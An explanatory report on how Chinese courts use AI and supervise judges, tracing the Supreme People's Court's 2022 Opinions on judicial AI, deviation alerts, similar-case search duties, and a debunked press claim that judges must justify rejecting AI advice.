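# China's Supreme People's Court rules on judicial AI and the duty to explain departures

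## How do Chinese courts decide cases, and what is a smart court?

In July 2022 a newspaper reported that judges in China must consult an artificial intelligence (AI) system on every case. According to the report, a judge who rejected the system's advice had to explain why in writing.

A rule like that would formally leave the decision with the judge but make it easier to follow the advice than to depart from it, because only a judge who departed from it would have to write an explanation, which superiors could read and criticise. The Supreme People's Court (SPC), China's highest court, also issues rules and policy to all lower courts. Its own policy on judicial AI, published that December, contains no duty to explain departures. Chinese judges must search for earlier cases, however, and their supervisors can stop a judgment from being issued. How far software can narrow a judge's freedom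 depends a good deal on those supervisors.

### Who decides, and who can intervene

China has basic, intermediate and high courts, with the SPC at the top. A single judge decides simple civil cases and minor criminal ones. Other cases go to a collegial panel of three, five or seven members. Most of the work is routine and falls to single judges, according to *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?* (Papagianneas, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the digitisation of Chinese courts.

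Court leaders (court presidents, division chiefs and their deputies) supervise these judges and help appraise them. Fan (樊, 2024) traces this authority to the way Chinese law describes judicial power in *院庭长审判监管权的机制与动因*, a study of why leaders supervise. The constitution describes courts as exercising this power, while the Judges Law describes judges as exercising it. Fan interprets this to mean that the court as an institution holds the power and the judge uses it on the court's behalf. Because the court answers for the outcome, it has a reason to watch how the judge works.

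For decades, court leaders read and signed judgments in cases they had not heard. No rule let a leader overturn a panel alone, and an SPC reform plan of 1999 expressly forbade it. But a judgment could not be issued without a leader's signature, so a leader could block one by refusing to sign. The system was opaque, and Papagianneas links it to widespread corruption and unlawful interference. The SPC began to dismantle it in pilot courts in 2013 and confirmed its abolition in 2015.

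After that, leaders could look into the substance of a pending case only if it was one of "four types": group disputes that might affect social stability; difficult cases with a large impact on society; cases that might conflict with judgments in similar cases from the same court or a higher one; and cases with signs of misconduct by the judge. In these cases, a leader may read the file, sit in on the hearing, ask for a report and ask the panel to reconsider, but may not impose a different result. In 2021 the SPC let courts supervise other cases in the same way, including likely death sentences and acquittals. A possible conflict with earlier judgments is therefore sufficient grounds for supervision, whether a colleague or a program finds it.

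A leader who still disagrees can send the case to two bodies inside the court. One of them, the professional judges' meeting, gives advice. Judges must take certain cases to it. Its view does not bind them, but according to Fan, departing from it can lead to a mark in the case-handling system, supervision by a court leader, a request to reconsider, or referral upwards. These procedures do not depend on any use of AI.

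A case referred upwards goes to the adjudication committee, a body of senior judges whose decisions the panel must carry out. People with leadership posts dominate its membership, and the court president can send it a case without a request from the panel. The empirical studies that Fan cites found that the committee hears a small and shrinking share of cases and mostly agrees with the panel. It still matters to an ordinary judge because a leader can invoke it.

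### Responsibility, appraisal and the return of review

The 2015 reform that removed the leaders' signature also made judges answerable for life for the cases they decide. Fan's companion study of court management from the same year, *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, describes three levels of liability. The most serious covers judges who break the law on purpose, or whose gross negligence leads to a wrong judgment with serious consequences. The second covers defects that do not change the result, such as a wrong citation or a procedural error. The mildest and most widespread is performance appraisal, where a judge who has done nothing wrong can still lose out by scoring worse than colleagues. Appraisal results affect grade, bonus, honours and the right to remain in a judge's post.

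Courts also score cases in bulk, using indicators such as the appeal rate, and pass the targets down to judges. One basic-level court that Fan studied tracked a ratio that rises when a dispute generates further proceedings, and set itself a target of 1.42 for 2023. Its managers converted this into three targets for each judge: how often parties accepted the first judgment, how often they petitioned for a retrial, and how often losing parties complied voluntarily. Judges who missed their targets lost points and could not compete for awards.

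It is less clear how strongly this affects judges. A manager told Fan that judges who handled cases well earned about 1,000 yuan a year more than those who handled them badly, that this was almost no incentive, and that judges tended to take turns receiving honours. But Fan interviewed court presidents, division chiefs and heads of management, so this is the view of supervisors, not of the judges they supervise. The SPC evidently wants the link to be stronger. In July 2026 it cut its national indicators from 16 to 11 and told courts to connect the evaluation of cases with the appraisal of people, according to its *梳理问题 研判态势 优简指标 狠抓落实* (2026). In November its president, Zhang Jun, described control over cases as the way to control the people who decide them, according to the SPC's *规范司法权力运行* (2026).

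However, Papagianneas reports research which found that judges became more willing to resist their leaders once they were personally liable for bad decisions. The reform also required leaders to record any interventions, which made some hesitate to intervene. But the legal scholar Xin He, whose survey Papagianneas cites, found that leaders often avoided recording them.

By 2023 the SPC had concluded that judges had too much discretion. Its official explanation, as Fan summarises it, was that leaders had become unwilling or afraid to supervise, and that quality and consistency had suffered. The older safeguard had applied to few cases. By one count, courts had marked only about 2% of cases as belonging to the four types. Judges had a reason not to mark them, because a marked case could not close until a leader agreed, and delays hurt the judge's performance figures.

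The remedy was *yuehe*, review by a court leader after the judge has drafted the judgment and before the court prints it. Courts must send the four types for review, along with many other categories defined by the kind of case, the judge or the level of the court. Leaders also review a random sample of the remaining drafts and any that judges submit voluntarily. The case-handling platform delivers the drafts automatically. A leader may correct the wording but may not change the result. A leader who objects can ask for reconsideration or refer the case to the two internal bodies.

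Chinese scholars disagree about how to characterize this. Wan Yi regards it as checking, unlike the old approval, because leaders cannot impose an outcome. Long Zongzhi objects that trial judges now need administrative clearance for their decisions. Fan, who discusses both views, notes that a judgment cannot go to print until the leader consents. This seems the decisive point, because it lets leaders block results they do not want.

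Leaders now commonly review cases. People's Court Daily's *护航改革发展稳定，思想领航法治征程* (2026) reports that they reviewed 37.4% of concluded cases, though it does not give an exact date for the figure. It also reports that parties accepted the outcome in 97.9% of reviewed cases, but without the acceptance rate for unreviewed cases, this figure does not show what review achieves.

The rules on review also allow software to take the place of a supervisor in some cases. If "intelligent assistance" or a similar mechanism has already made outcomes uniform in a category of case, a court may take that category off the compulsory list.

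### Statutes, interpretations and opinions

An SPC "opinion" (*yijian*) is a policy document addressed to lower courts, unlike an opinion in English-speaking courts, which gives a judge's reasons in a case.

The national legislature, the National People's Congress, and its Standing Committee pass statutes, which every judge must apply. Under a power granted by the legislature, the SPC issues judicial interpretations, which are formal rules on how courts are to apply the law. These have legal force, and judges cite them in judgments alongside statutes. An SPC opinion lacks that status, so a judge cannot cite it as the legal basis of a judgment. Interpretations usually have the prefix *Fashi* in their document numbers, and policy documents, such as the 2022 opinion on AI, usually have *Fafa*.

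Judges cannot ignore the SPC's opinions, which reach them through local rules, case-handling software and appraisal. Papagianneas explains that the SPC uses opinions to start a reform, leaves the details to local courts, and gathers the results into national guidance a few years later. Supervision of the four types of cases followed this pattern. High courts in Hunan, Ningxia and Jilin wrote their own measures in 2018 and 2019, the SPC issued common guidance in 2021, and local courts then had to bring their rules into line. Opinions can also go beyond the statutes. Fan points out that legislation provides only for the panel to ask that a case go to the adjudication committee, and that the president's power to send one there without such a request comes from reform documents.

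### Why "like cases alike" became a priority

Chinese courts are officially expected to judge like cases alike (*tong'an tongpan*). This aim is common to legal systems, but in China it also responded to a crisis of confidence in the courts. Courts had convicted people on erroneous facts or thin evidence, sometimes to meet the quotas of anti-crime campaigns. They had little power relative to the police and local government, and litigants learned that protesting, or threatening to, could change a result. In this setting, judges' discretion looked like an opening for bribes and pressure. Papagianneas describes the reforms after 2013 as an attempt to win back public trust, partly by making outcomes more uniform.

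Legal systems can also keep judgments consistent through shared methods of interpretation and appeal courts that correct outliers. According to Fan, Chinese reformers found these too loose and too slow, and made consistency a task for court management. Fan argues that this keeps the power to set or change a standard with the court's supervisors, while individual judges have a strong incentive to follow the existing line because it is the safest and quickest course. Fan infers this from judges' incentives and does not measure how often judges act on them.

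Heavy caseloads also give courts a reason to use software. Courts nationwide took in 166 million cases between January 2023 and September 2026, or about 3.7 million a month, according to People's Court Daily. An earlier reform had reduced the number of court staff entitled to decide cases, to raise their quality, and the remaining judges' workload grew. In its *把务“虚”做“实”* (2026), the SPC still speaks of "many cases, few judges" and calls for AI to assist both trial work and court management. Software could help judges who have little time to look up how colleagues decided similar disputes, and division chiefs who have little time to read every draft.

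### The smart court programme

The SPC began a five-year plan for court computing in 2013 and brought the term "smart court" into its annual work report in 2016. A smart court is an ordinary court that puts case handling, court management and AI assistance on shared digital platforms. Building smart courts is a programme of reform, so two of them may run quite different software.

Electronic files came first because the rest of the system depends on them. In 2016 the SPC told courts to create digital records while a case was in progress instead of scanning the paper afterwards. A public database of judgments, open since 2013, held more than 137 million decisions by November 2022, although in 2021 the SPC had begun to restrict what it showed. Over the same period, courts began to handle more of the litigation process online. Jilin province moved the existing stages of a lawsuit onto the internet,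 while Zhejiang worked with the e-commerce company Alibaba on a new procedure for disputes over online sales.

Assistance tools use this material. Faxin, a legal database that the SPC launched in 2016, later gained a function that reads a case file and sends the judge relevant statutes and earlier cases. Shanghai's high court and the speech-recognition company iFlytek built the 206 System, which helps police, prosecutors and judges check evidence in criminal cases. Papagianneas sorts the system's 26 functions into assistance, management and oversight. The oversight functions include recording interrogations and even adjudication committee meetings.

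Supervising judges was part of the programme from the start. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in criminal justice, lists closer monitoring of judges among the programme's goals. When a judge works on an online platform, each step leaves a record that managers can inspect without the judge knowing. Some systems warn managers when a judge's draft departs from a model built on similar cases. Fan argues that court technology could have supported judges' independence but has mostly served management. His examples include a platform that marks underperforming judges in a different colour and a court that records the panel's confidential deliberations. These examples come from selected courts, and some from the courts' own publicity, so they show that such tools exist but not how many judges work under them.

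Local courts bought or built their own AI systems, often to incompatible standards, which is one reason to be cautious about any claim that all Chinese judges consult the same AI. The SPC has since moved towards a national case-handling system called "one network", and it is testing its own large language model on that system in some intermediate and basic courts. It is also drafting new opinions on AI-assisted adjudication. Participants at its consultation meetings in November 2026 agreed that judges must lead and technology assist, with judges responsible for decisions and court leaders for supervision, according to the Supreme People's Court's *法官主导、技术辅助、提质增效* (2026).

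### Human review, automation bias and anchoring

"Judges lead, technology assists" describes a form of human review, often called human-in-the-loop, in which a person must examine a machine's output and can reject it before it takes effect. A judge who can reject a suggested sentence but has no time to check it against the case file has little more than formal control.

Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output. It can lead a judge to accept a wrong recommendation even when the case file contradicts it, or to stop looking for problems because the program raised no warning.

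Anchoring is the tendency of the first figure a person sees to pull their later estimate toward it. A judge who sees "36 months" before opening the file may choose a sentence closer to that number than a colleague who never saw it, even if the judge distrusts the software that produced it. A prosecutor's sentencing demand can have the same effect.

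## Did the Supreme People's Court order judges to consult AI and explain disagreement?

Neither the journal paper behind the 2022 newspaper report nor the policy the SPC issued five months later orders judges to consult AI or to explain in writing why they reject its advice. The policy gives users of court AI a right to decline it, but it also lets supervisors use AI output and supports software that warns supervisors when a judgment deviates. A judge can therefore decline the software's help and still have a superior ask about the result.

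### From an engineering paper to a rule

The claim began with a July 2022 article in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. In *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen reported that AI had a role in every verdict and that judges had to consult it and justify rejecting its advice. Chen based the article on a paper that had just appeared in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The paper's lead author, Xu Jianfeng, directed the SPC's information centre, so readers had some reason to treat it as official.

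Other outlets changed the claim when they repeated it. EurAsian Times wrote that the new system "requires the judges to consult AI on each case", which attributes the obligation to the software. The Decoder, a technology news site, described a Supreme Court rule under which judges must follow the AI's advice or add a written justification to the case documents. That duty is stricter than the one the newspaper reported, since a judge can consult a system and then disagree with it. The Decoder gives no title, number or date for the rule.

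*A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) is an engineering paper about how to join tens of thousands of separately built court information systems into one working system. It proposes a mathematical model of information, a way of charting which systems exchange data, and 65 indicators for checking performance. Neither the English text nor the Chinese original contains a sentence requiring judges to consult AI or to explain why they rejected its advice.

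The passage closest to such an order lists the case-handling system's functions. According to Xu and colleagues, the system "can provide" judges with help through nearly the whole process. It catalogues electronic files, recommends legal provisions and similar cases (decided cases that resemble the pending one in facts, disputed points and legal issues), helps generate documents and corrects errors in them. The passage describes what the software can do, but not what happens when a judge ignores a recommendation. The 65 indicators measure such things as storage volume, response delay, hours between failures and user satisfaction, but none counts how often judges accept or reject recommendations.

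Two other statements in the paper may have encouraged a stronger reading. Xu and colleagues write that the network reaches the desks of all judges in China, and Chen quoted Xu to that effect. Xu and colleagues also report that the national data platform has covered close to 100% of court cases since August 2015. But that figure includes any case the platform holds data on, even if the judge never opened the recommendation tool.

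Local courts have very different systems, which is a reason to doubt any uniform national duty. According to the paper, the systems differ because financial rules require the SPC and local courts to spend their system budgets separately. Each court's systems serve that court first, and support higher courts only as far as they can.

Chen's figures also differed from the paper's. Xu and colleagues write that smart courts can reduce judges' clerical work by more than 30%, but they don't explain how they measured this. The newspaper reported it as a cut of over a third in a judge's average workload, although clerical work is only part of what a judge does. Xu and colleagues put the time the public saved between 2019 and 2021 at 200,000 person-years. Chen gave 1.7 billion working hours, which is about 200,000 years if every hour of the day and night counts as work (200,000 × 8,760 = 1.75 billion).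 At 2,000 working hours a year, the total would be 400 million.

The savings figure was misreported in a similar way. The paper estimates that society saved 302.4 billion yuan over the same three years. Chen compared the sum with half of what China spends on lawyers in a year, and The Decoder then reported it as a saving in legal fees. Errors like these make it unsafe to accept the sentence about written explanations from the newspaper alone, when the paper behind the article contains nothing to support it, though they do not show that the sentence is false.

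Chen may have had another source, such as an interview or a local court's practice. The sentence may also be a garbled account of a real duty. Since 2020 the SPC has required judges to search for similar cases in certain kinds of dispute, and sometimes to respond to cases that a party cites. Someone who knew about that duty, and knew that judges often searched with AI tools, could have confused the two. This is a guess, but it would explain both parts of the claim.

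Even if the sentence had been in the paper, it would not have bound anyone, because a journal article cannot impose duties on judges. Xu and five colleagues were writing about system design. They cite three SPC documents for the rules, on online litigation, online mediation and the online operation of courts. They credit these documents with formalizing the use of technology, but do not say that the documents require judges to follow or respond to AI.

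The Decoder cites Chinese critics whose objections apply even without such a rule. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, argued that the technology narrows judges' discretion and sidelines their experience and training, and warned that technology companies could erode judicial power. Sun Yubao, a judge in Yangzhou, thought that people expected too much of AI and that the judge's role needed strengthening. Other critics feared that judges would follow the system to avoid challenging it, even where it had picked the wrong law or cases. Judges could do this even under a policy that leaves the choice entirely to them.

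### What the 2022 Opinions provide

The Supreme People's Court's actual policy is *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, which took effect on 8 December 2022. The Opinions have 20 articles and apply nationwide. They are a policy document without the force of law, so a litigant would find it hard to enforce them.

The rules aim partly to help judges and partly to manage them. Article 2 sets two deadlines. By 2025 courts were to have a fairly complete system of AI applications that noticeably reduced judges' routine work, helped keep the judiciary honest and improved court management. By 2030 AI is to provide high-level support at every stage of a case. The next five articles set out principles, followed by five on permitted uses, five on building the systems and three on organisation and security.

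Article 5 bears most directly on the newspaper's claim. Under this article, AI may not replace a judge in deciding a case, however advanced the technology becomes, and its output may serve only as a reference. People make the decisions, the court's trial bodies exercise the power to judge, and whoever decides a case is responsible for it. All users may choose whether to use judicial AI and may stop at any time.

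A duty to consult AI on every case would contradict that right to choose. Article 5 neither imposes nor forbids a duty to explain departures, meaning a rule that whoever departs from a recommendation must give reasons. Its wording does not clearly stop a local court from letting judges ignore a recommendation but asking them to type a reason into a box on the screen. The SPC did not write that a person may ignore a recommendation without justification, though that is a sensible reading of the article's purpose, since the recommendation is only a reference.

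Article 5 is also narrower than a guarantee of judicial independence. It requires people to make the decision but does not specify which people, because the "trial bodies" that exercise the power to judge include the adjudication committee as well as the single judge and the panel. If a committee reads a software warning and directs a panel to change its result, people have still made the decision.

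Article 6 requires the AI system to be explainable. It does not require judges to explain why they disagree with it, as the newspaper report said they must. Courts must make sure that data collection, the processing of legal language, the reasoning behind decision support and the way services interact with users can all be explained, tested and verified. Whoever puts a product into use must also describe its functions, performance and limits in terms that users can easily understand.

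This gives judges a basis for asking what a tool can and cannot do. But the article leaves more detailed scrutiny to the "relevant responsible bodies", which it does not define, and it does not mention the parties or their lawyers. A defendant could not cite Article 6 to demand to know why a program had classed a proposed sentence as unusual. The article also requires the process and results of AI use to be traceable, so a system would presumably record what it recommended. The SPC did not specify whether the system should also record that the judge rejected the recommendation, or who may see that record.

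Articles 8 and 9 list ways AI can assist with casework. Article 8 supports evidence guidance, suggestions of statutes and similar cases, decision support for every category of case, and software that drafts and checks legal documents. One stated purpose is to make judgments more uniform. Article 9 covers clerical tasks such as sorting files, filling in forms and producing transcripts, which involve little judicial discretion.

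Article 10, under the separate heading of AI assistance for judicial management, supports deviation alerts, software warnings that a draft or issued judgment differs markedly from the results of similar cases. The same sentence supports checks on enforcement cases that courts closed without full recovery, automatic monitoring for irregular conduct by judges, and the control of corruption risks. Judges can see from this list that the SPC has placed unusual results next to misconduct. Article 10 does not define a deviation, set a threshold for one, name who receives the alert, or require the judge to answer it. It leaves these important choices to local courts and their suppliers.

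Comparing the Chinese text with the SPC's own English translation turns up several differences, and some of them affect the meaning.

| Article | Chinese wording, closely translated | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Users may leave the interaction "at any time" (随时) | Users may "terminate their interface", with no mention of time |
| 5 | "Adjudicating personnel" (审判人员) always make the decision | The "judicature" makes it |
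| 8 and 10 | "Support" (支持) the listed applications, with no subject named | "People's courts shall support the development of" them |
| 10 | "Early warning of the degree of deviation of a case's judgment" (案件裁判偏离度预警) | Warning of "deviation of adjudicative criteria" |
| 10 | "Automatic patrols" (自动巡查) for irregular judicial conduct | "Inspection of judicial irregularities" |

The Chinese text of Article 5 is more protective than the English. It lets a judge stop using a tool partway through a case, and it refers to the people who decide as individuals, where the English refers to an institution. The English text of Article 10 is milder than the Chinese because it omits the word "automatic", which obscures the fact that a program would monitor judges without anyone requesting it.

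The translation of deviation alerts matters more. An English reader could take "adjudicative criteria" to mean legal standards, and so think an alert means that a judge misapplied the law. The Chinese phrase refers to how far a judgment deviates, which suggests a measured distance, but does not state what it deviates from. A judgment can be far from the usual result because the judge made a mistake, because the case was unusual, or because earlier judges were too harsh.

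Article 4 has some bearing on that last possibility because it requires that flaws in data or models not affect the fairness of a trial or its outcome. A court that took this seriously would check whether the past judgments behind its alerts were fair. Article 20 provides for ethics reviews, compliance reviews and security assessments, but the Opinions do not assign anyone to audit alerts.

Article 18 is in tension with the right to decline to use AI. It tells courts to value AI highly, seek funding, invest in publicity and training, and guide their staff to participate fully, with the aim of achieving breakthroughs. Judges break no rule if they don't use the software. But a court president who has bought a system and wants to show results can cite the Opinions when urging judges to use it, and the Opinions contain no procedure for a judge who feels pressured.

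### Whether declining assistance also ends monitoring

Suppose a judge hearing a loan dispute closes the panel of suggested cases and writes the judgment from the file and the statutes. A program on the court's platform then compares the draft with past results and sends an alert to the division chief. The judge has fully exercised the right in Article 5, but doing so did not prevent the comparison.

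This arguably breaches Article 5. The right belongs to "users of every kind" and covers AI "products and services" in general, and the Chinese text lets users withdraw at any time. If a judge can refuse the comparison when it is offered as advice, it seems odd that the judge's superior can still receive it as a warning. Judges would then have a right not to look at the software's output, even though it could still have consequences for them.

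The right to decline probably does not extend to monitoring, although the SPC has not said so. The rules let users decline "assistance" and leave an "interaction", but an alert can go to a division chief without the judge accepting any assistance or interacting with the software. The chief is arguably the user in that case, and may choose to accept the software's help. Article 5 expressly allows AI output to serve as a reference for the supervision and management of trials, as well as for trials themselves. Article 10 would make little sense if judges could opt out, because the same list includes anti-corruption tools, which a corrupt judge would have reason to switch off.

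Court platforms can obtain the data without the judge's cooperation. Xu and colleagues describe a management system that gathers business and technical data in real time and uses them for judicial supervision, among other things. Jia Yu (贾宇, 2024), in *论数字法院*, a study of "digital courts", describes models that continuously check quality and issue risk warnings inside the court. Such checks would continue even if a judge closed a window. Jia treats help with cases and help with supervision as two branches of the same project, but insists that the judge's primary role must not change. Jia is describing what a digital court should be, so this is not evidence that every court checks every judgment.

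Article 5 does put one limit on supervisors. AI output is only a reference for them too, so a court leader may not treat an alert as proof that a judgment is wrong. This limit may be weak in practice, because a leader can start looking into a case without proof of an error. A possible conflict with earlier judgments is enough, and an alert can identify one.

A judge who rejects a poor AI suggestion for good reasons is therefore more likely to face questions from a superior than one who accepts it, although on paper both have the same freedom and bear the same responsibility for the result. Rejecting the suggestion may set off a deviation alert, while a judgment that follows it will not if it resembles earlier ones. How often this happens depends on local software and procedures, which the Opinions do not describe.

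### Statements and drafts since 2022

The SPC's public position on who decides cases has hardly changed. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, said in the annual work report to the national legislature on 9 March 2026 that AI must keep an assisting role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Caixin called this a red line in its headline, but both points were already in Article 5. Zhang also said that work on AI-assisted trial systems should proceed steadily and prudently, a more cautious tone than the 2022 call for breakthroughs.

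In September 2026 the SPC issued another set of opinions, on disputes about AI that come before the courts. Its title also mentions AI, so readers can easily confuse it with the rules on judges' own use of AI. According to *涉AI换脸拟声、“AI幻觉”侵权等，最高法发布首个人工智能纠纷案件裁判规则* (Liu [刘], 2026), its 24 articles cover faked faces and voices, harm from false chatbot output, price discrimination by algorithm, self-driving cars, intellectual property and crime. Four articles deal partly with procedure. They address how courts establish technical facts and examine evidence, and what to do about people who use AI to gather evidence improperly or submit false material.

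Those procedural articles address what parties bring to court. None of the five parts Liu summarises regulates judges' use of AI to find cases or write judgments, and none creates a duty to explain departures. SPC vice-president Tao Kaiyuan acknowledged that the document could not cover every kind of AI case and that many questions needed more practical experience.

The SPC plans to set rules for judges' own use of AI in opinions that it put out for consultation in November 2026, under the working title Opinions on Regulating AI-Assisted Adjudication. According to the SPC's account of the two consultation meetings, participants agreed that the quality of judgments comes first, that courts must never pursue efficiency one-sidedly, and that nobody should push ahead blindly for publicity or to be first.

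At the meetings, one official suggested moving the draft's "red lines" and list of prohibited uses into a separate chapter and making them clearer, so the draft evidently contains some prohibitions. Another asked for it to distinguish generative AI from AI that analyses large data sets, and to define which of them it regulates. If the final text covered only generative AI, it would govern software that drafts judgments but could leave deviation alerts that rely on statistical comparison still governed by Article 10 of the 2022 Opinions, which contains very little about them.

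A third suggestion was to test systems for ethical problems before use, monitor them throughout and evaluate them afterwards. That would subject the software to continuous checks, whereas Article 10 mainly provides for checks on judges. Participants also praised the plan to build the SPC's case database and its internal legal question-and-answer service into the assistant. They expected this to help courts apply the law more uniformly and give parties in different regions judgments of equal quality. Judges would probably find a tool that draws on those official sources harder to disregard than one from a local supplier, even if its output remained only a reference.

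The speakers included legislators, political advisers, scholars, lawyers and officials from central agencies. Zhang Linghan, who had criticised the technology's effect on judicial discretion years earlier, was among the scholars, but the SPC published the comments without names. One participant recommended consulting more front-line judges. The SPC's list of speakers does not include these judges as a group, though they would have to decide whether to follow the assistant.

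The account of the meetings does not mention a duty to consult AI, a duty to explain a rejection, or the right to decline assistance. It keeps the arrangement in which judges decide and court leaders supervise, which leaves the limits of Article 5 uncertain. The final text could settle this by stating whether a judge's refusal is recorded and whether a supervisor may ask about it.

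## Which rules make judges search earlier cases and explain departures?

In many disputes, Chinese judges must search for earlier cases, and they must sometimes give written reasons for not following one. The SPC created these duties in documents issued between 2018 and 2024, and some provincial high courts added their own. The duties concern what other judges have decided or advised. A judge does not have to give reasons merely because a program recommended a different result.

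### Which earlier cases carry weight

Chinese law is mainly statutory, and earlier judgments generally do not bind later courts. The main exception is the guiding case, which the SPC selects and expects lower courts to follow in similar disputes. The SPC published the first batch in 2011. Other kinds of official case have multiplied since then, and *The Evolution, Structure, and Challenges of China's Case Guidance System* (Cao, 2026) describes a system of several layers with different legal effects.

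The main difference between these layers is that courts should "refer to" (*canzhao*) a guiding case but need only "consider" (*cankao*) other cases. *"应当参照"* (2024), a study of the duty to refer, interprets it as applying only if the pending case resembles the guiding case, and as allowing the judge to then adjust the outcome for differences between the two. A guiding case also cannot replace a statute. A court may quote one as a reason for its decision but may not cite it as the legal basis, as Laney Zhang (2020) of the US Library of Congress explains in *Supreme People's Court Issues Guidance on Similar-Case Searches*.

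Most disputes have no guiding case on point. There were only 173 guiding cases at the end of 2021, according to *How "Case Law" Works in the Chinese Courts*, an account by Yuan, a law student who had interned in three Chinese courts. Reference cases, which the SPC approves for its Case Database, come next in authority after guiding cases. The SPC also publishes "typical cases", edited accounts of judgments that show lower courts how it wants them to handle a kind of dispute. No authoritative guidance defines typical cases or ranks them against one another, according to *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, a post on legal scholar Susan Finder's blog, Supreme People's Court Monitor.

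### When judges must search

In December 2018 the SPC issued opinions on judicial responsibility, *关于进一步全面落实司法责任制的实施意见* (2018), that told courts to require searches for similar cases. The judge in charge of a case had to write a search report if the applicable law was in dispute or if the result might differ from that of similar cases. The judge also had to explain the findings to the panel or the professional judges' meeting. The opinions did not specify where to search or what to put in the report.

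The SPC supplied those details in July 2020 in the 2020 Search Opinions, which it issued as trial guidance. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020) lists four situations in which a judge must search:

- Someone proposes sending the case to the judges' meeting or the adjudication committee.
- The rules for deciding the case are unclear or conflicting.
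- A court president or division chief demands a search under their supervisory powers.
- Other circumstances call for one.

A routine case with a clear rule therefore needs no search. The second trigger is awkward to apply because a judge may have to search to learn that courts disagree. Under the third, a division chief who finds a planned result odd can order a search, however simple or difficult the law is, and the judge must then account for the results.

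The judge starts with guiding cases, then moves to the SPC's typical cases and judgments, then to cases and judgments from the province's high court, and finally to judgments of the next higher court and the judge's own court. A judge who finds a similar case at one level may stop there. Except for guiding cases, the judge should give priority to cases from the past three years.

In comments that Supreme People's Court Monitor published on Yuan's account, the law professor Donald Clarke remarked on this preference for recent cases. He thought the practice looked like a bureaucratic mechanism for reducing errors, driven by something other than the common law's respect for precedent. The search order supports this view, because it directs judges to what their superiors have recently decided.

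The judge must record the search in the trial report (an internal memorandum on the case) or in a separate search report. The record includes who searched, when, on what platform and by what method, what they found, and how the judge used the results. Wang and Sun (王, 孙, 2020), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write in *对最高人民法院《关于统一法律适用加强类案检索的指导意见（试行）》的解读* that courts must also regularly compile their search results, share them within the court system and file them with the court above.

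Litigants and their lawyers cannot read the search reports, which go into the auxiliary file. If the case goes to a higher court, that file is sent with it. Within the court, the panel, the judges' meeting and sometimes the adjudication committee read the reports.

The search reports these readers receive may contain little analysis. In Yuan's experience, a judge's assistant or an intern usually did the search, and people paid little attention to which database a case came from. The reports often copied the reasoning of earlier cases without explaining how it applied to the pending one. Yuan worked at a branch of the SPC and at courts in Shenzhen and Shanghai, where staff were probably more used to working with cases than staff in poorer regions.

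Some high courts wrote their own search rules before the SPC did. Beijing's high court issued trial rules in December 2019 that required searches in all ordinary civil cases, and Jiangsu's issued rules on compulsory search reports two weeks before the SPC's guidance. A Beijing judge could therefore have to search when the national rules alone would not require it. Wang and Sun conclude from the comparison with Beijing that the SPC wanted to leave individual courts more room to decide how much to search.

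According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, the SPC issued measures on the uniform application of law in November 2021 that widened the search duty for cases it hears itself. The measures list nine situations in which judges must search. Some involve legal uncertainty, but others involve political or institutional risk, such as a group dispute that might affect social stability, wide public attention, or an allegation that the judge broke the law in handling the case. Judges must also search if a party relies on a guiding case or an earlier SPC judgment. The duty covers more kinds of dispute than before, but judges need only search guiding cases and the SPC's own judgments, which is a narrower range of sources.

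### What judges must explain to the parties

When a prosecutor or party cites a guiding case, Article 10 of the 2020 Search Opinions requires the court to state in the reasoning of its judgment whether it referred to the case and why. If they cite any other kind of case, the court may answer in the judgment or by other means, such as a remark at the hearing.

Supreme People's Court Monitor predicted in 2020 that judges would tend to answer orally to reduce their exposure under the judicial responsibility rules. A written explanation gives a higher court something to criticise. But the judge's answer is the parties' only way to check whether the court's internal search reflected the earlier cases accurately.

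The internal explanation is sometimes much fuller than the public one. While working at the SPC's Third Circuit Court in 2018, Yuan read a report in which a judge's assistant proposed a result contrary to an earlier decision of the SPC's First Circuit Court and refuted that decision's reasoning point by point. Yuan regretted that the judgment left out this analysis, which lawyers and other courts could have used.

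A duty to answer also does little to restrain judges if almost any answer is acceptable. *论背离指导性案例及其限制* (Lu 陆, 2022) examines judgments that openly declined to follow guiding cases, and separates distinguishing from departing. The rules allow a judge to distinguish a guiding case by showing that its key facts differ from those of the pending case. A judge departs from a guiding case by not applying its rule even though the key facts are alike.

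In December 2018 and again in August 2020, Lu looked for departures by searching the public judgments database for references to guiding cases. The searches returned 1,001 and 2,113 judgments, of which only a small number openly departed from a guiding case. The count excludes judgments in which judges ignored a relevant guiding case without mentioning it.

A court in Shandong accepted that a company was in serious management difficulties, as in a guiding case that allowed dissolution. But the court refused to dissolve the company because home buyers might suffer and start petitioning the authorities. Lu objects that the harm was speculative and that continued deadlock might have hurt the buyers more.

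A court in Qingdao gave a much weaker reason. A man injured his back when a lift dropped suddenly, and he had to pay most of his medical costs because of an existing weakness in his spine. He cited a guiding case about a traffic victim with a similar weakness. The court replied that China is not a case-law country and that the guiding case was merely for reference.

The individual judgments that Lu analyses have case numbers from 2014 to 2018, so they cannot show the effect of Article 10. But the Qingdao court would arguably have satisfied Article 10's wording, since it stated that it had not followed the guiding case and gave a reason. Appeals offer limited help because a Chinese case normally ends after one appeal, usually heard in a local court. Lu proposes that parties who allege a departure be allowed to appeal directly to the SPC. Liu Zheng, a scholar Lu cites, suggested in 2018 that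 courts set up a system of "departure reports" for judges who do not follow guiding cases.

### What happens when a panel plans to depart

Judges may also have to give their superiors an explanation. Article 8 of the 2018 responsibility opinions applies when a judgment might create a new standard or change the one that the same court or a higher court has applied in similar cases. The case should then go to the judges' meeting or the adjudication committee before the panel issues its decision.

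The meeting only gives advice, but a panel that rejects its unanimous or majority view must record this and its reasons in the case-handling system and ask the division chief or court president to supervise. The chief or president may send the case to the adjudication committee. The committee's decision and reasons should appear in the judgment unless the law requires secrecy. Article 8 does not require the panel to publish its own reasons for disagreeing with the meeting.

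This duty resembles the 2022 newspaper claim more closely than the search rules do. A judge who rejects advice has to type an explanation into a computer system, but the advice comes from other judges. A reader who knew that the explanation went into a smart court platform could have mistaken it for a reply to the platform's AI, although there is no direct evidence that this happened.

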